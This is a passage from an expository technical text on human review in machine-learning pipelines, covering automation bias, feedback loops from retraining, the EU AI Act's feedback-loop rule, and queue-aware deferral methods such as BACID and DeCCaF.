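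In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 clinicians, who marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In the first stage, some of the clinicians saw ten recommended concepts after marking a term. The recommendations did little harm. Clinicians who saw them took a median of 3 seconds per term, compared with 6 for the others, and were at least as accurate overall. They searched further 85% of the time when the list lacked a correct answer and 17% of the time when it contained one.

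The clinicians were easier to mislead when they had reason to expect a correct answer. For one group, the researchers removed the correct concept from the list for a quarter of the less obvious terms. On those terms, that group searched further 73% of the time and got 53% right, while the other groups got 76% right.

The second stage used pre-filled annotations. The system had already marked a term and chosen its concept, and clinicians could accept both with one click. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong concepts, with individual rates from 8% to 58%. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Flags showing the system's confidence made no noticeable difference, and the clinicians who accepted more errors had not been less competent in the first stage.

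The pre-filled annotations had a larger effect on what the clinicians left out. Among the terms the system had not marked, clinicians who saw its annotations marked a median of 58%, and those who worked without them marked 74%. Only three people worked without them, so that comparison is rough, but the changes within individuals showed the same pattern. Between the stages, the share of these unmarked terms that people found fell by 12% on average with pre-filled annotations and rose by 4% without. In exit surveys, participants said the annotations had made the remaining terms easier to find.

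A model trained on these notes would learn that many of the terms it had missed were not medical terms. Levy and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to simple yes-or-no decisions, but such decisions often have parts. For example, if the hiring company's software highlights a gap in someone's career, the engineer may spend less time on the rest of the application.

#### Do retrained suggestions make it worse?

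In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared suggestions from a fixed model with those from a model that kept learning from the person it advised. They asked 21 students to sort tweets about pandemic measures into four categories. Both models began with 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The table shows the students' results on 60 control tweets with known answers. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

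| Suggestions | Accuracy | Agreement between students (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Retrained model | 0.83 | 0.65 |

These gains overstate the benefit, because the control tweets were among the 200 that the experts had labelled for training. The fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' answers on 97% of the control tweets and the retrained model's on 94%, but the initial model was right on only 68% of tweets held out from training. The results show that students do better with suggestions that are nearly always right, but not how often they would accept a wrong one.

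The study's acceptance rates are more relevant to feedback. Students accepted 73% of the fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, compared with 68% and 69% for the model that retrained between suggestions. Trust did not grow between rounds, and Beck and colleagues found no general amplification of bias. But the students differed widely. The student who accepted the most suggestions in the second round had a model that changed relatively little, as one would expect if it was retrained mostly on its own answers.

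Beck and colleagues also excluded a student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Excluding the student was sensible in an experiment, but a working pipeline may well have such a reviewer, and a deferrer that rewards agreement with the classifier would rate that reviewer highly.

In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), 54 crowdworkers sorted customers' questions into 21 categories. Those with an AI assistant were 6% more accurate than those without. One version of the assistant was right 44% of the time and another 59%, but the workers' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers concluded that people can tell when predictions are wrong. Another possible explanation is that the interface showed the assistant's top five categories, and even the weaker version's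 top five included the correct one 86% of the time.

Every model in these experiments made frequent mistakes, which regularly reminded people to check. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare. The 2021 results are therefore weak evidence about how reviewers would treat a current model's suggestions.

#### Why agreement becomes misleading

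Showing reviewers a model's predictions can make them seem more reliable, because they agree more often, while making them less accurate. Suppose three reviewers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases when they work alone, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases. The company then shows them predictions from a model that is right 70% of the time, and on half of the cases all three accept the prediction without checking it.

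The reviewers' accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 75%, but any two reviewers now agree on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 84% of cases. A method that infers accuracy from agreement and assumes independent errors would estimate each reviewer's accuracy at 91%. Three matching answers may contain little more information than the model's prediction did, so a pipeline that relies on committees has a particular reason to collect reviewers' answers before any of them sees the model's suggestion.

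### Help that changes the outcome

Some pipelines train on outcomes, such as whether a patient goes into hospital, instead of people's judgements, and this can create a different kind of feedback. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines risk scores that lead someone to act before the outcome occurs. If the action works, the people whom the model rated as high-risk do well. A new model trained on their outcomes then underestimates the risk that similar people would face without the action.

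Suppose the hiring company also uses a model to predict which new employees will leave within a year. A manager reviews everyone with an estimated risk of 0.3 or more and gives them a mentor. For one type of employee, the risk is 0.4 without a mentor and 0.2 with one. Each year, the company replaces the model with a version retrained on the latest results.

| Year | Model's estimate | Mentor? | Share who leave |
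|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | No | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.4 |

Every new model fits the previous year's results perfectly, but the company withdraws the mentors every second year because they reduced departures the year before. If 100 such employees join each year, an average of 30 leave per year, compared with 20 if the company had never retrained the first model.

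Liley and colleagues call this procedure naive updating. They write each new estimate as a function h of the current one, so ρ₁ = h(ρ₀), ρ₂ = h(ρ₁) and so on. A higher estimate leads to more help and therefore to a lower observed risk, so h slopes downwards and has exactly one value at which the estimate stays the same. Whether the estimates reach that value depends on how strongly the help responds to them.

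Suppose the company gives more hours of mentoring to people with higher estimates, and the share who leave is 0.4 minus half the estimate. Starting from 0.4, the estimates go to 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.275, and settle at about 0.267. But if the share who leave is 0.4 minus the whole estimate, the estimates alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever. In general, Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of h, the function that maps each estimate to the next, is −1 or steeper at the stable value, the estimates cannot settle unless they start exactly there, and they eventually swing between two values.

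Retraining can also settle on a bad result. An estimate of 0.267 is accurate because 26.7% of employees leave when they get the amount of mentoring that a score of 0.267 triggers. Only 20% left in the first year, when the estimate was too high for people with mentors and therefore prompted more help. Retraining makes the estimate match the outcome it leads to, which is a different aim from keeping as many employees as possible.

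Naive updating can also make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the method of fitting the model improves but the model's measured performance declines, because interventions prompted by the previous model have changed the outcomes. An organisation that compared the measured performance of the two models might reject the improvement.

A fraud team faces a similar problem if it labels payments by whether money was lost. When an analyst blocks a suspicious payment, there is no loss, so the next model may learn that such payments are safe. Using the analyst's judgement as the label avoids this feedback, but the label is then only as reliable as the analyst.

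#### What a hold-out group costs

The most direct remedy in Liley and colleagues' paper is a hold-out set, a group of people for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show the risk without the help a score would have triggered. If the hiring company holds out a random ten of its 100 at-risk employees each year and gives the other 90 a mentor, it should expect 22 departures instead of 20, still far fewer than the average of 30 under naive updating.

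However, ten people are too few for a reliable estimate. If the true risk is 0.4, there is about a one in six chance that two or fewer of them leave, which would put the estimate below 0.3 and end the mentoring. The company would have to combine several years of hold-out results. Holding people out also raises an ethical problem, which Liley and colleagues acknowledge, because people in the group lose the benefit of the score. That loss may be tolerable if it leads to two extra resignations, but may not be if it leads to two avoidable medical emergencies.

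They also propose modelling the intervention explicitly, using data from earlier rounds, or choosing the interventions directly instead of letting the score determine them. All of these require the organisation to know who received help. A company that pooled equal amounts of data from before and after the mentoring began would estimate a risk of 0.3, which is wrong for people with mentors and for people without. If it records who had a mentor, it can estimate both rates from the same data.

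### Safeguards before the next version

Suggestions help reviewers decide faster and often more accurately, but they make the answers less useful as labels. Levy and colleagues consider full assistance reasonable when people will use the output directly, but warn of feedback when a model will train on it. In a closed pipeline, people use the answers directly and the model also trains on them.

The pipeline can collect two answers instead. The reviewer first judges the case without seeing the prediction, and the pipeline stores that answer for training. It then reveals the prediction, and the reviewer can change the decision. Levy and colleagues suggest something similar for clinical notes but did not test it. In their version, one person annotates without pre-filled suggestions and a second adds anything the first missed. Collecting two answers is slower because the first takes as long as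 unassisted work. The company could lose less time by hiding the prediction on a random half of deferred cases and training mainly on those.

Hiding predictions is of little use later if nobody can tell which procedure produced each answer. Levy and colleagues' platform stores whether each annotation was manual or a suggestion. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked a translation system's output to keep it out of the training data for the system's successor. A deferral pipeline can track sources more easily because it handles every case itself and can record the source at the time. The table shows one reasonable way to use such a record.

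| Source of the label | How the model may have affected it | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, before seeing the prediction | It chose which cases to defer | Full weight |
| Reviewer, after seeing the prediction | It may have anchored the answer | Reduced weight |
| Classifier alone | It produced the answer | Leave out |
| Later outcome | It may have triggered help | Include, with the help recorded |

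It is hard to decide how much to reduce the weight of an anchored answer. Levy and colleagues point to training methods that correct for noisy labels, but these need an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs. A closed pipeline could get a rough estimate by comparing how often reviewers agree with the model when they can see its prediction and when they can't.

Keeping old data slows any drift, because the model could not have influenced labels made before its launch. Taori and Hashimoto's procedure never discards data. When they trained each new image model on a random sample no larger than the first dataset, the bias grew more, which suggests that the size of the dataset also matters. But old labels become a smaller share of the data with every round, and in the dog experiment the original 50,000 made up a tenth by the end. Old labels can also be out of date. If the company now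 hires for different skills, its earliest decisions will pull the model towards the old ones. Liley and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell from such data whether the world has changed or an intervention has worked.

The last safeguard is to keep the current model in use until its replacement passes a fixed test. For the hiring company, the test could use 500 past applications that a panel has judged without seeing any prediction. Neither those applications nor the panel's answers should enter the training data. The control tweets in the study by Beck and colleagues show how easily overlap between test and training data can make a system look better than it is.

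A test on 500 applications can detect a general decline but not one that affects a small group. If the model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 25 of the applicants have long career breaks, and the model is right on about 80% of those, the standard error for that group is 8 points. The company would need to add many more applications from this group and require the model to pass on each group separately, since average accuracy can rise while bias grows. Where the label is a later outcome, the test cases should come from people who received no help, or the comparison will have the same flaw as naive updating.

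### Correcting a model without retraining it

Some models store examples that people can add or remove, so a correction does not require retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) applies this idea to PatchCore, which detects defects in photographs of manufactured products. PatchCore keeps a memory bank of numerical descriptions of small patches from normal images. It flags a new image if any of its patches is too far from everything in the bank.

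When an inspector says a flagged product is normal, the system adds patches from that image to the bank, and the change takes effect immediately. A novelty gate admits only patches that differ enough from those already stored. When the system misses a defect, it deletes the five stored patches nearest to the most unusual part of the image.

Abbas and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random defective product gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. They corrected the system on some images and tested it on others. The system started with only ten normal images of each of 15 product and material types. Corrections improved its AUROC on 12 types and significantly reduced it on none. Where the system had scored meaningfully below a fully trained one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap.

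The results were more mixed when the system began with a full set of images. Without the gate, corrections improved the results for four types and significantly worsened them for four others. With the gate, the same four improved and only one, a metal grid, got significantly worse. For toothbrushes, AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.927.

Measuring AUROC on the corrected images would have been misleading, because the bank then contains patches from those images and memorisation pushes AUROC towards 1. Without the gate, AUROC on the corrected images kept rising even for products on which the system was getting worse at judging new images.

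This approach removes some of the feedback described above. The model's own predictions never enter the bank as labels, and each correction is a separate edit that an engineer can inspect. But a control experiment showed that the same labels would have produced equal gains if the developers had used them in the original training. The benefit is that corrections can be made quickly and with little effort, though they contain no more information than ordinary labels.

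Correcting the bank also fails to solve the closed pipeline's main problem. Adding normal patches produced all of the improvement, and deleting patches after a missed defect had almost no effect. In practice, the system can therefore learn to flag less but not to flag more. If an inspector mistakenly calls a cracked part normal, similar cracks may stop triggering alarms, and inspectors would no longer see the parts that could reveal the mistake. The experiments did not test this, because the simulated inspector always gave the correct answer. Abbas and colleagues expect mislabelling to do the most harm when the bank is small, which is also when corrections help most.

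### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act addresses this problem in high-risk systems that keep learning after their release. Under paragraph 4 on robustness, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

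The Act's rule on feedback loops does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the rule's wording.

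The rule seems to cover pseudo-labels, and probably also suggestions that sway reviewers, since in both cases an output affects later training data. It is less clear whether it covers prejudice that starts with the reviewers, because the Act refers to biased outputs of the system. The rule also does not specify which measures to use or set a limit on how much bias may grow. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions more generally.

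The European Union regulation confirms a grace period for types of system already on the market when the rules begin to apply, provided their design does not change significantly. Its explanation of the grace period does not mention retraining, so a company that retrains its model every month may not know whether its system still qualifies.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. For companies that use a high-risk system but did not develop it, the article specifically mentions cases in which outputs influence future inputs. It permits them to check for such bias but does not require it.

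## How many cases can the reviewers take, and in what order?

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 cases an hour, its threshold defers 12% of them (120 cases), and the reviewers can finish 100 an hour. The backlog grows by 20 cases an hour. After eight hours, 160 cases are waiting, and a newly deferred case waits about 1.6 hours if the reviewers take the oldest first.

Lowering the deferral rate to 10% would fix this only if the volume never changed. Suppose instead that 1,100 cases an hour arrive during a 12-hour day and 500 an hour at night, with reviewers working around the clock. A 12% deferral rate produces an average of 96 cases an hour, which is within capacity, but by evening the backlog is 384 cases and the wait is almost four hours. The reviewers spend most of the night catching up, then have time for 96 more reviews before morning. To match their capacity at all times, the pipeline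 would have to defer 9.1% of cases by day and 20% at night.

The threshold should therefore depend on the queue, as it does in KL-PBD. Saketos and colleagues found that taking the queue into account helped only when deferred questions piled up.

### How much people review at Meta

Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023, according to company figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month and spent one minute per post, they could have looked at 144 million posts, or 0.24% of the total, leaving automated systems to decide nearly all the rest.

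The figures from 2026 are shares of the review work. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report from June, says that large language models have taken over about half of Meta's human review requests this year. People still usually handle users' appeals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that Meta itself said AI does 50% of its content review. That figure presumably also covers only work that people would otherwise have done, since automated systems already decided far more than half of all posts in 2023. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the company wants AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year.

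Fewer requests do not mean shorter queues if the staff shrinks too. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November *Guardian* report in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If requests fall by half and a team loses two-thirds of its people, each remaining person has 50% more cases, and probably harder ones. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta disputes the criticism and says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people. We can't tell from these figures whether Meta's backlog has grown, because they don't include counts of cases and reviewers.

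### Three decisions about each post

Deferral methods usually make one choice per case, between the model and a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng instead use three decisions for each social media post: classification (whether the post stays up or comes down as soon as it arrives), admission (whether it joins the queue for human review), and scheduling (which waiting post the next free reviewer sees).

The automatic classification stands until a reviewer reverses it, so a post in the queue is either visible or removed while it waits. The delay does harm only if that classification is wrong. At the hiring company, by contrast, a deferred applicant has no decision until a reviewer makes one.

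In the model, a post does an amount of harm c in each period that it is visible. A negative c means that the post is worth keeping. People look at the post for ℓ periods, its lifetime. The pipeline can see the post's type, such as a text or a video on a certain subject, but only a reviewer can see c. For a given type, keeping a post costs E[max(c, 0)] per period on average, and removing it costs E[max(−c, 0)]. The classifier chooses the cheaper option, which leaves an expected loss per period of

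$$r=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]\big\}$$

Without a review, the total expected loss is rℓ. With a review after d periods, it is only rd.

Moderation systems commonly send reviewers the posts whose average harm is closest to zero. This is the best use of reviewers' time if harm follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every type of post, but it can be a poor use if the spread differs between types.

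| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per period | 0.1 or −0.1, equally likely | 2 (20% of posts) or −1 (80%) |
| Average harm | 0 | −0.4 |
| Automatic decision | Either | Keep |
| Expected loss per period, r | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Type A is exactly borderline, but a mistake about it causes little loss. Reviewing a type B post prevents eight times as much loss per period, even though type B looks safe on average. Expected loss also depends on how long people view a post, so a type A post viewed for 80 periods has the same expected loss as a type B post viewed for ten.

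### The BACID rule

Lykouris and Weng call their method BACID, for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay". Idiosyncrasy here means the difference between an individual post and the average for its type. BACID admits a post of type k to the review queue when

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k\;\geq\;Q_k$$

where Qₖ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, multiplied by a constant β, and the right side stands for the delay that one more post would cause. A type with a high expected loss can build up a long queue before BACID stops admitting it. A type with a low expected loss gets in only when few similar posts are waiting. When the reviewers fall behind, the queues fill and admissions drop, without anyone having to forecast the volume.

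To schedule reviews, BACID multiplies the length of each type's queue by how fast reviewers handle that type. It then sends them the oldest post from the type with the highest result. Harm isn't part of this calculation, but the admission rule has already let more harmful types have longer queues.

Facebook has ordered its queues by harm more directly. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presented a simulator for planning review capacity and setting priorities. According to Lykouris and Weng, each queue in the simulated system ranks posts by a review value that depends on predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. The system can also reserve a percentage of reviews for particular queues, so that low-ranked ones do not wait forever.

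#### Why reviewing everything fails as badly as reviewing nothing

Suppose one post arrives each period, all posts are of one type, and a single reviewer takes two periods on average to finish a post. At best, the reviewer handles half of the posts immediately and the classifier decides the rest, for a loss of rℓ/2 per period. A model-only policy loses rℓ per period, so its regret is rℓ/2 per period.

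A human-only policy sends every post to the reviewer, and the queue grows by one post every two periods. Eventually each post waits longer than its lifetime, so the review comes too late to matter. Lykouris and Weng state that this policy's regret is at least rℓ/6 after 21 lifetimes. Their calculation also implies that the policy's loss approaches rℓ in the long run, the same as if nobody reviewed anything.

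A fixed threshold can be just as bad in the worst case, because every arriving post could be of a type that the threshold doesn't send to review.

BACID's regret grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the simple policies' regret in this example becomes 100 times larger and BACID's bound about ten times larger. The reason is visible in the choice of β. A larger β admits more posts, so fewer go without a review. If the benchmark must review posts in the period when they arrive, BACID's loss from unreviewed posts exceeds the benchmark's by at most 1/β per period. But a larger β also lengthens the queues. With K types and harm of at most about 1 per period, waiting costs roughly Kβℓ. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal:

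$$\frac1\beta+K\beta\ell=2\sqrt{K\ell}\quad\text{at}\quad \beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K\ell}}$$

If the benchmark can use reviewing time from w neighbouring periods instead of one, the bound grows in proportion to w.

No fixed rule based on queue length can improve much on the square root. Lykouris and Weng consider a pipeline where the arrival rate equals the review rate, so that the queue goes up and down at random, and r is 1. If the pipeline stops admitting posts when Θ are waiting, the loss per period is at least

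$$\frac{\ell+\Theta(\Theta-1)}{4\Theta+2}$$

For a lifetime of 400 periods, this is 19.1 with a limit of 5 waiting posts, 9.5 with a limit of 20 and 20.9 with a limit of 80. The queue turns away too many posts when the limit is 5 and keeps them waiting too long when it is 80.

#### The simulation with changing staff levels

Lykouris and Weng simulated BACID over 500,000 periods with two types of post. Borderline posts, with an average harm of 0.1, arrived in 40% of periods. Mostly harmless posts, with an average harm of −1, arrived in 20%. The standard deviation of harm was 1 for both. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for 1,000, and the cycle repeated. The nine could finish 0.45 posts per period and the two could finish 0.10, for an average of 0.38. That is slightly less than the arrival rate of the borderline posts alone, so the backlog would keep growing under a rule that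 sent only those posts to review.

The comparison included the model-only and human-only policies, two rules that always reviewed one type and never the other, and a rule that was given the arrival rates and staff levels in advance and adjusted admissions to fit them. None of these took the queue into account. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The other policies' regret was much higher and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

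For a lifetime of 500, the settings imply that the model-only policy's regret is about 61 per period. BACID's rule allows at most six borderline posts and two harmless ones to wait at once, so waiting can add no more than about 2.3 per period to its regret. The rule with advance knowledge probably did badly because it used all of the reviewers' capacity on average, which left them no spare time to catch up when reviews took longer than expected.

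### Reviews that teach the classifier

BACID requires the expected loss r for each type, which a real pipeline has to learn from its own reviews. A common approach uses an optimistic estimate, the highest r that is still plausible. A type with few reviews then has a high estimate, which should bring it more reviews. KL-PBD's pessimism about the model works in much the same way, since both raise the estimated value of a review when evidence is scarce.

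In this setting, however, optimism can leave a whole type of post unreviewed. In Lykouris and Weng's example, text posts are harmful half of the time and videos 95% of the time, with harm of 1 or −1 per period. People view texts for 96 times as long as videos. If a video's lifetime is one unit, reviewing a text prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 96 = 48, while even the most optimistic estimate of the loss prevented by reviewing a video is 1. If enough texts are already waiting when the first video arrives, the text queue stays longer than the video queue and the reviewer always works on texts. Lykouris and Weng prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the reviewer reviews no videos over T periods.

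The optimistic rule correctly gives a review little value for any one video, but it ignores what the label would reveal about all the others. When none of the videos has been reviewed, the classifier estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them up. A single review would usually change that, and about 100 would be enough to decide whether to leave them up under the paper's confidence bounds.

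The solution, OLBACID, adds a second, label-driven queue. A post enters this queue if the queue is empty and it is still unclear whether posts of that type are harmful on average, meaning that the confidence interval for their average harm extends below −γ and above γ. The small constant γ excludes types for which a wrong default would matter little. Reviewers always take the post in this queue next.

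The queue holds only one post at a time because labels arrive late. Without this limit, if 200 videos appeared at once, all of them would enter before the first label came back, although 100 would be enough. The limit does not cap the queue's share of reviewing time, since another post can enter as soon as one leaves. The texts in the example have an average harm of exactly zero, so it would take about 1.8 million reviews to rule them out at the simulation's settings. Needing so many reviews did no damage in the simulation, because texts were also the best use of the reviewer's time, but it could waste capacity on a type where individual mistakes have minor consequences.

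The simulation ran for 100,000 periods with one reviewer, who finished a post every two periods on average. Texts had a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000. Only texts arrived during the first 5,000 periods. After that, 40% of posts were videos, or about 38,000. The optimistic rule reviewed none of the videos and left them all up, including about 36,000 harmful ones. OLBACID learned early that videos were usually harmful. Its advantage was largest for videos of intermediate lifetime, because very short-lived videos do little harm when the classifier gets them wrong, and long-lived ones are valuable enough for the optimistic rule to review them anyway.

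Real platforms have far more than two types of post. With thousands of types, counting only the waiting posts of the same type makes a crowded queue look almost empty, and the pipeline admits too many posts. A third version, COLBACID, counts all the waiting posts that take about as long to review as the new one. It also uses posts' features to apply what it learns about one type to similar types.

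All three versions assume that reviewers are always right, that a post does the same harm in every period and that the pipeline knows the post's lifetime. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge these limits. Assuming constant harm probably makes slow reviews look better than they are. If a post gets most of its views in the first hour, a review two hours later prevents little of the harm, however long the post remains online.

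### Limits for individual reviewers

BACID treats the reviewers as one pool, but people differ in skill and working hours. Reviewers at Facebook could take posts only from queues that matched their skills, such as the languages they knew. Matching each post to the best reviewer can slow the pipeline, because that person may be busy. *QUEST* describes this trade-off and notes that it is hard to quantify when conditions keep changing.

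In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) set a separate case limit for each reviewer. They point out that without limits, a reviewer who is better than the others at every kind of case would get all of them. A penalty for deferring that the developer sets during training cannot guarantee that the reviewer gets 50 cases on Monday and none on Tuesday, their day off.

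The DeCCaF method uses a single model for the whole team. The model estimates the probability that a reviewer would judge a case correctly, given the case's features and the reviewer's identity. It can learn from a history in which only one person reviewed each case. It can also learn patterns that the reviewers share, such as difficulty with a certain kind of application, from everyone's answers together, which helps when there are few from each person.

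The system then assigns a batch of cases together. If p̂ᵢₐ is the estimated probability that decision-maker a is right about case i, and Aᵢₐ is 1 when a gets the case and 0 otherwise, the aim is

$$\max_A\sum_i\sum_a \hat p_{ia}A_{ia}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a A_{ia}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_j$$

The first condition assigns every case to exactly one decision-maker, and the second assigns reviewer j exactly Hⱼ cases. Replacing the equals sign in the second condition with "at most" makes Hⱼ an upper limit. (The published formula minimises the sum, but it is clear from the text that the sum should be maximised.) The limits are used only at this stage, so changing the work schedule does not require retraining.

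Assigning cases jointly, rather than one at a time, can make a large difference. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one alert, and the model estimates the following probabilities of a correct decision.

| | Alert 1 | Alert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Finn | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the system assigns the alerts one by one, Eva gets alert 1 and Finn is left with alert 2, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving alert 1 to Finn and alert 2 to Eva raises this to 1.80.

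Alves and colleagues use a general-purpose solver with a time limit, and found no significant gain from running it for more than 60 seconds. As written, the problem is a standard transportation problem, which linear programming can solve exactly even for large batches. Delay is the bigger practical problem, because the system has to collect a batch before it can assign anything. A longer interval between batches gives better matches but makes cases wait longer.

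#### The fraud-review benchmark

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications for a team of nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. In the training period, each alert went to one randomly chosen analyst, so each analyst made about 2,900 decisions.

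The six test scenarios differed in the share of legitimate applications the alert model flagged (5% or 15%) and in how much worse it was to miss a fraud than to reject an honest customer. Each scenario had its own simulated team of analysts. Each analyst, like the classifier, had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The alternatives included random assignment and a method that trained a separate accuracy model for each analyst. When the best analyst for an alert had no time left, that method moved on to the next best.

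The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where missing one fraud costs 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Missed fraud vs. false rejection | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random | Separate models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times worse | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 times | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
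| 15% | 88 times | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 times | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, 6% to 15% below that of the separate models. In the first scenario, its advantage was within the margin of error, and it beat the separate models in only 13 of 25 test runs. In the other five scenarios, it beat them in at least 19 of 25. The 25 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they combined five training histories with five sets of work limits for the same simulated team.

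Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the analysts jointly helps, but their experiment doesn't isolate that benefit. DeCCaF also assigned alerts as a batch, while the method with separate models assigned them one at a time. Some of the gain may therefore come from the better assignment, as in the example with Eva and Finn. In the two scenarios where missing a fraud was 88 times worse, neither method distinguished an analyst's right decisions from the wrong ones better than chance. DeCCaF still cut costs by 15% compared with random assignment in one of those scenarios. Alves and colleagues suggest that a system can gain in such conditions by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

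A closed pipeline can use DeCCaF's assignment step but not its training method as it stands, because the training requires known correct answers to estimate how often each reviewer is right.

Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to the reviewers. The best analyst may get the hardest alerts, make more mistakes than before and look worse in a performance review. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison. The answers would also help to retrain the system if reviewers' behaviour changes.

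### When a case changes while it waits

An applicant may send a corrected CV while the first version is in the queue, or a user may edit a post just after a reviewer approves it. The longer the delays, the more often cases will change in this way. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language-model systems that need a person's approval before an irreversible action, such as publishing a translation or merging a code change.

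Many such systems record only that someone approved an action, but a guarded commit also records what they approved. The record contains a hash of the item (a short code that changes if the content does), the evidence the reviewer saw and the policy version in force. A separate program holds the only credential that can carry out the action, and it compares the item with the record before acting. If the item has changed since approval, the program blocks the action, and the case can go back to a reviewer.

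The same record would be useful for training. If a pipeline stores a reviewer's answer with the latest version of a post, the classifier may learn from a label for content the reviewer never saw. The hash shows which version the reviewer labeled, but not whether the edited post still needs a review, so the pipeline should also rerun the classifier and the deferrer after each edit.

Policy changes are harder to handle. The system locks the policy version when it starts to process an action, and checks that the approval used the same version. A case that is waiting when the rules change could therefore pass the check under the old rules. To apply the new rules, an organisation would have to restart the process for every case in the queue.

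Repeat reviews also take up capacity. In the example with day and night volumes, the pipeline deferred an average of 96 cases an hour to reviewers who could finish 100. If edits cancel 5% of approvals and those cases return to the queue, the load rises to about 101 an hour, and the backlog never clears.

Reusing stored decisions can reduce the reviewers' load when the same case comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions and reused an earlier answer whenever the recorded context matched exactly. This would have avoided 0.9% of reviews for code changes written by AI, 16.8% for machine translations and 72.0% for suggestions to writers. But the reused answer differed from the person's decision in about 4%, 32% and 38% of those cases respectively. Another rule, which skipped review for short translations that seemed low-risk, conflicted with the person's decision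 about 63% of the time.

Answers to matching cases can differ without either being a mistake, since a writer may reject a suggestion one day and accept it the next. They can also differ because the match left out something that mattered to the reviewer. If the hiring company reused an earlier rejection because two application forms were identical, it would ignore the information outside the form, which was the reason to have a person review the case.

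## How does the work change the reviewers' accuracy?

BACID treats every review as correct, and most other deferral methods assume that a reviewer's chance of being right on a given case never changes. But reviewers can become less accurate during a shift. Their accuracy can also depend on which cases the pipeline sends them and what information it shows about those cases, so the pipeline can change the accuracy that its deferral rule relies on.

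### Does accuracy fall during the day?

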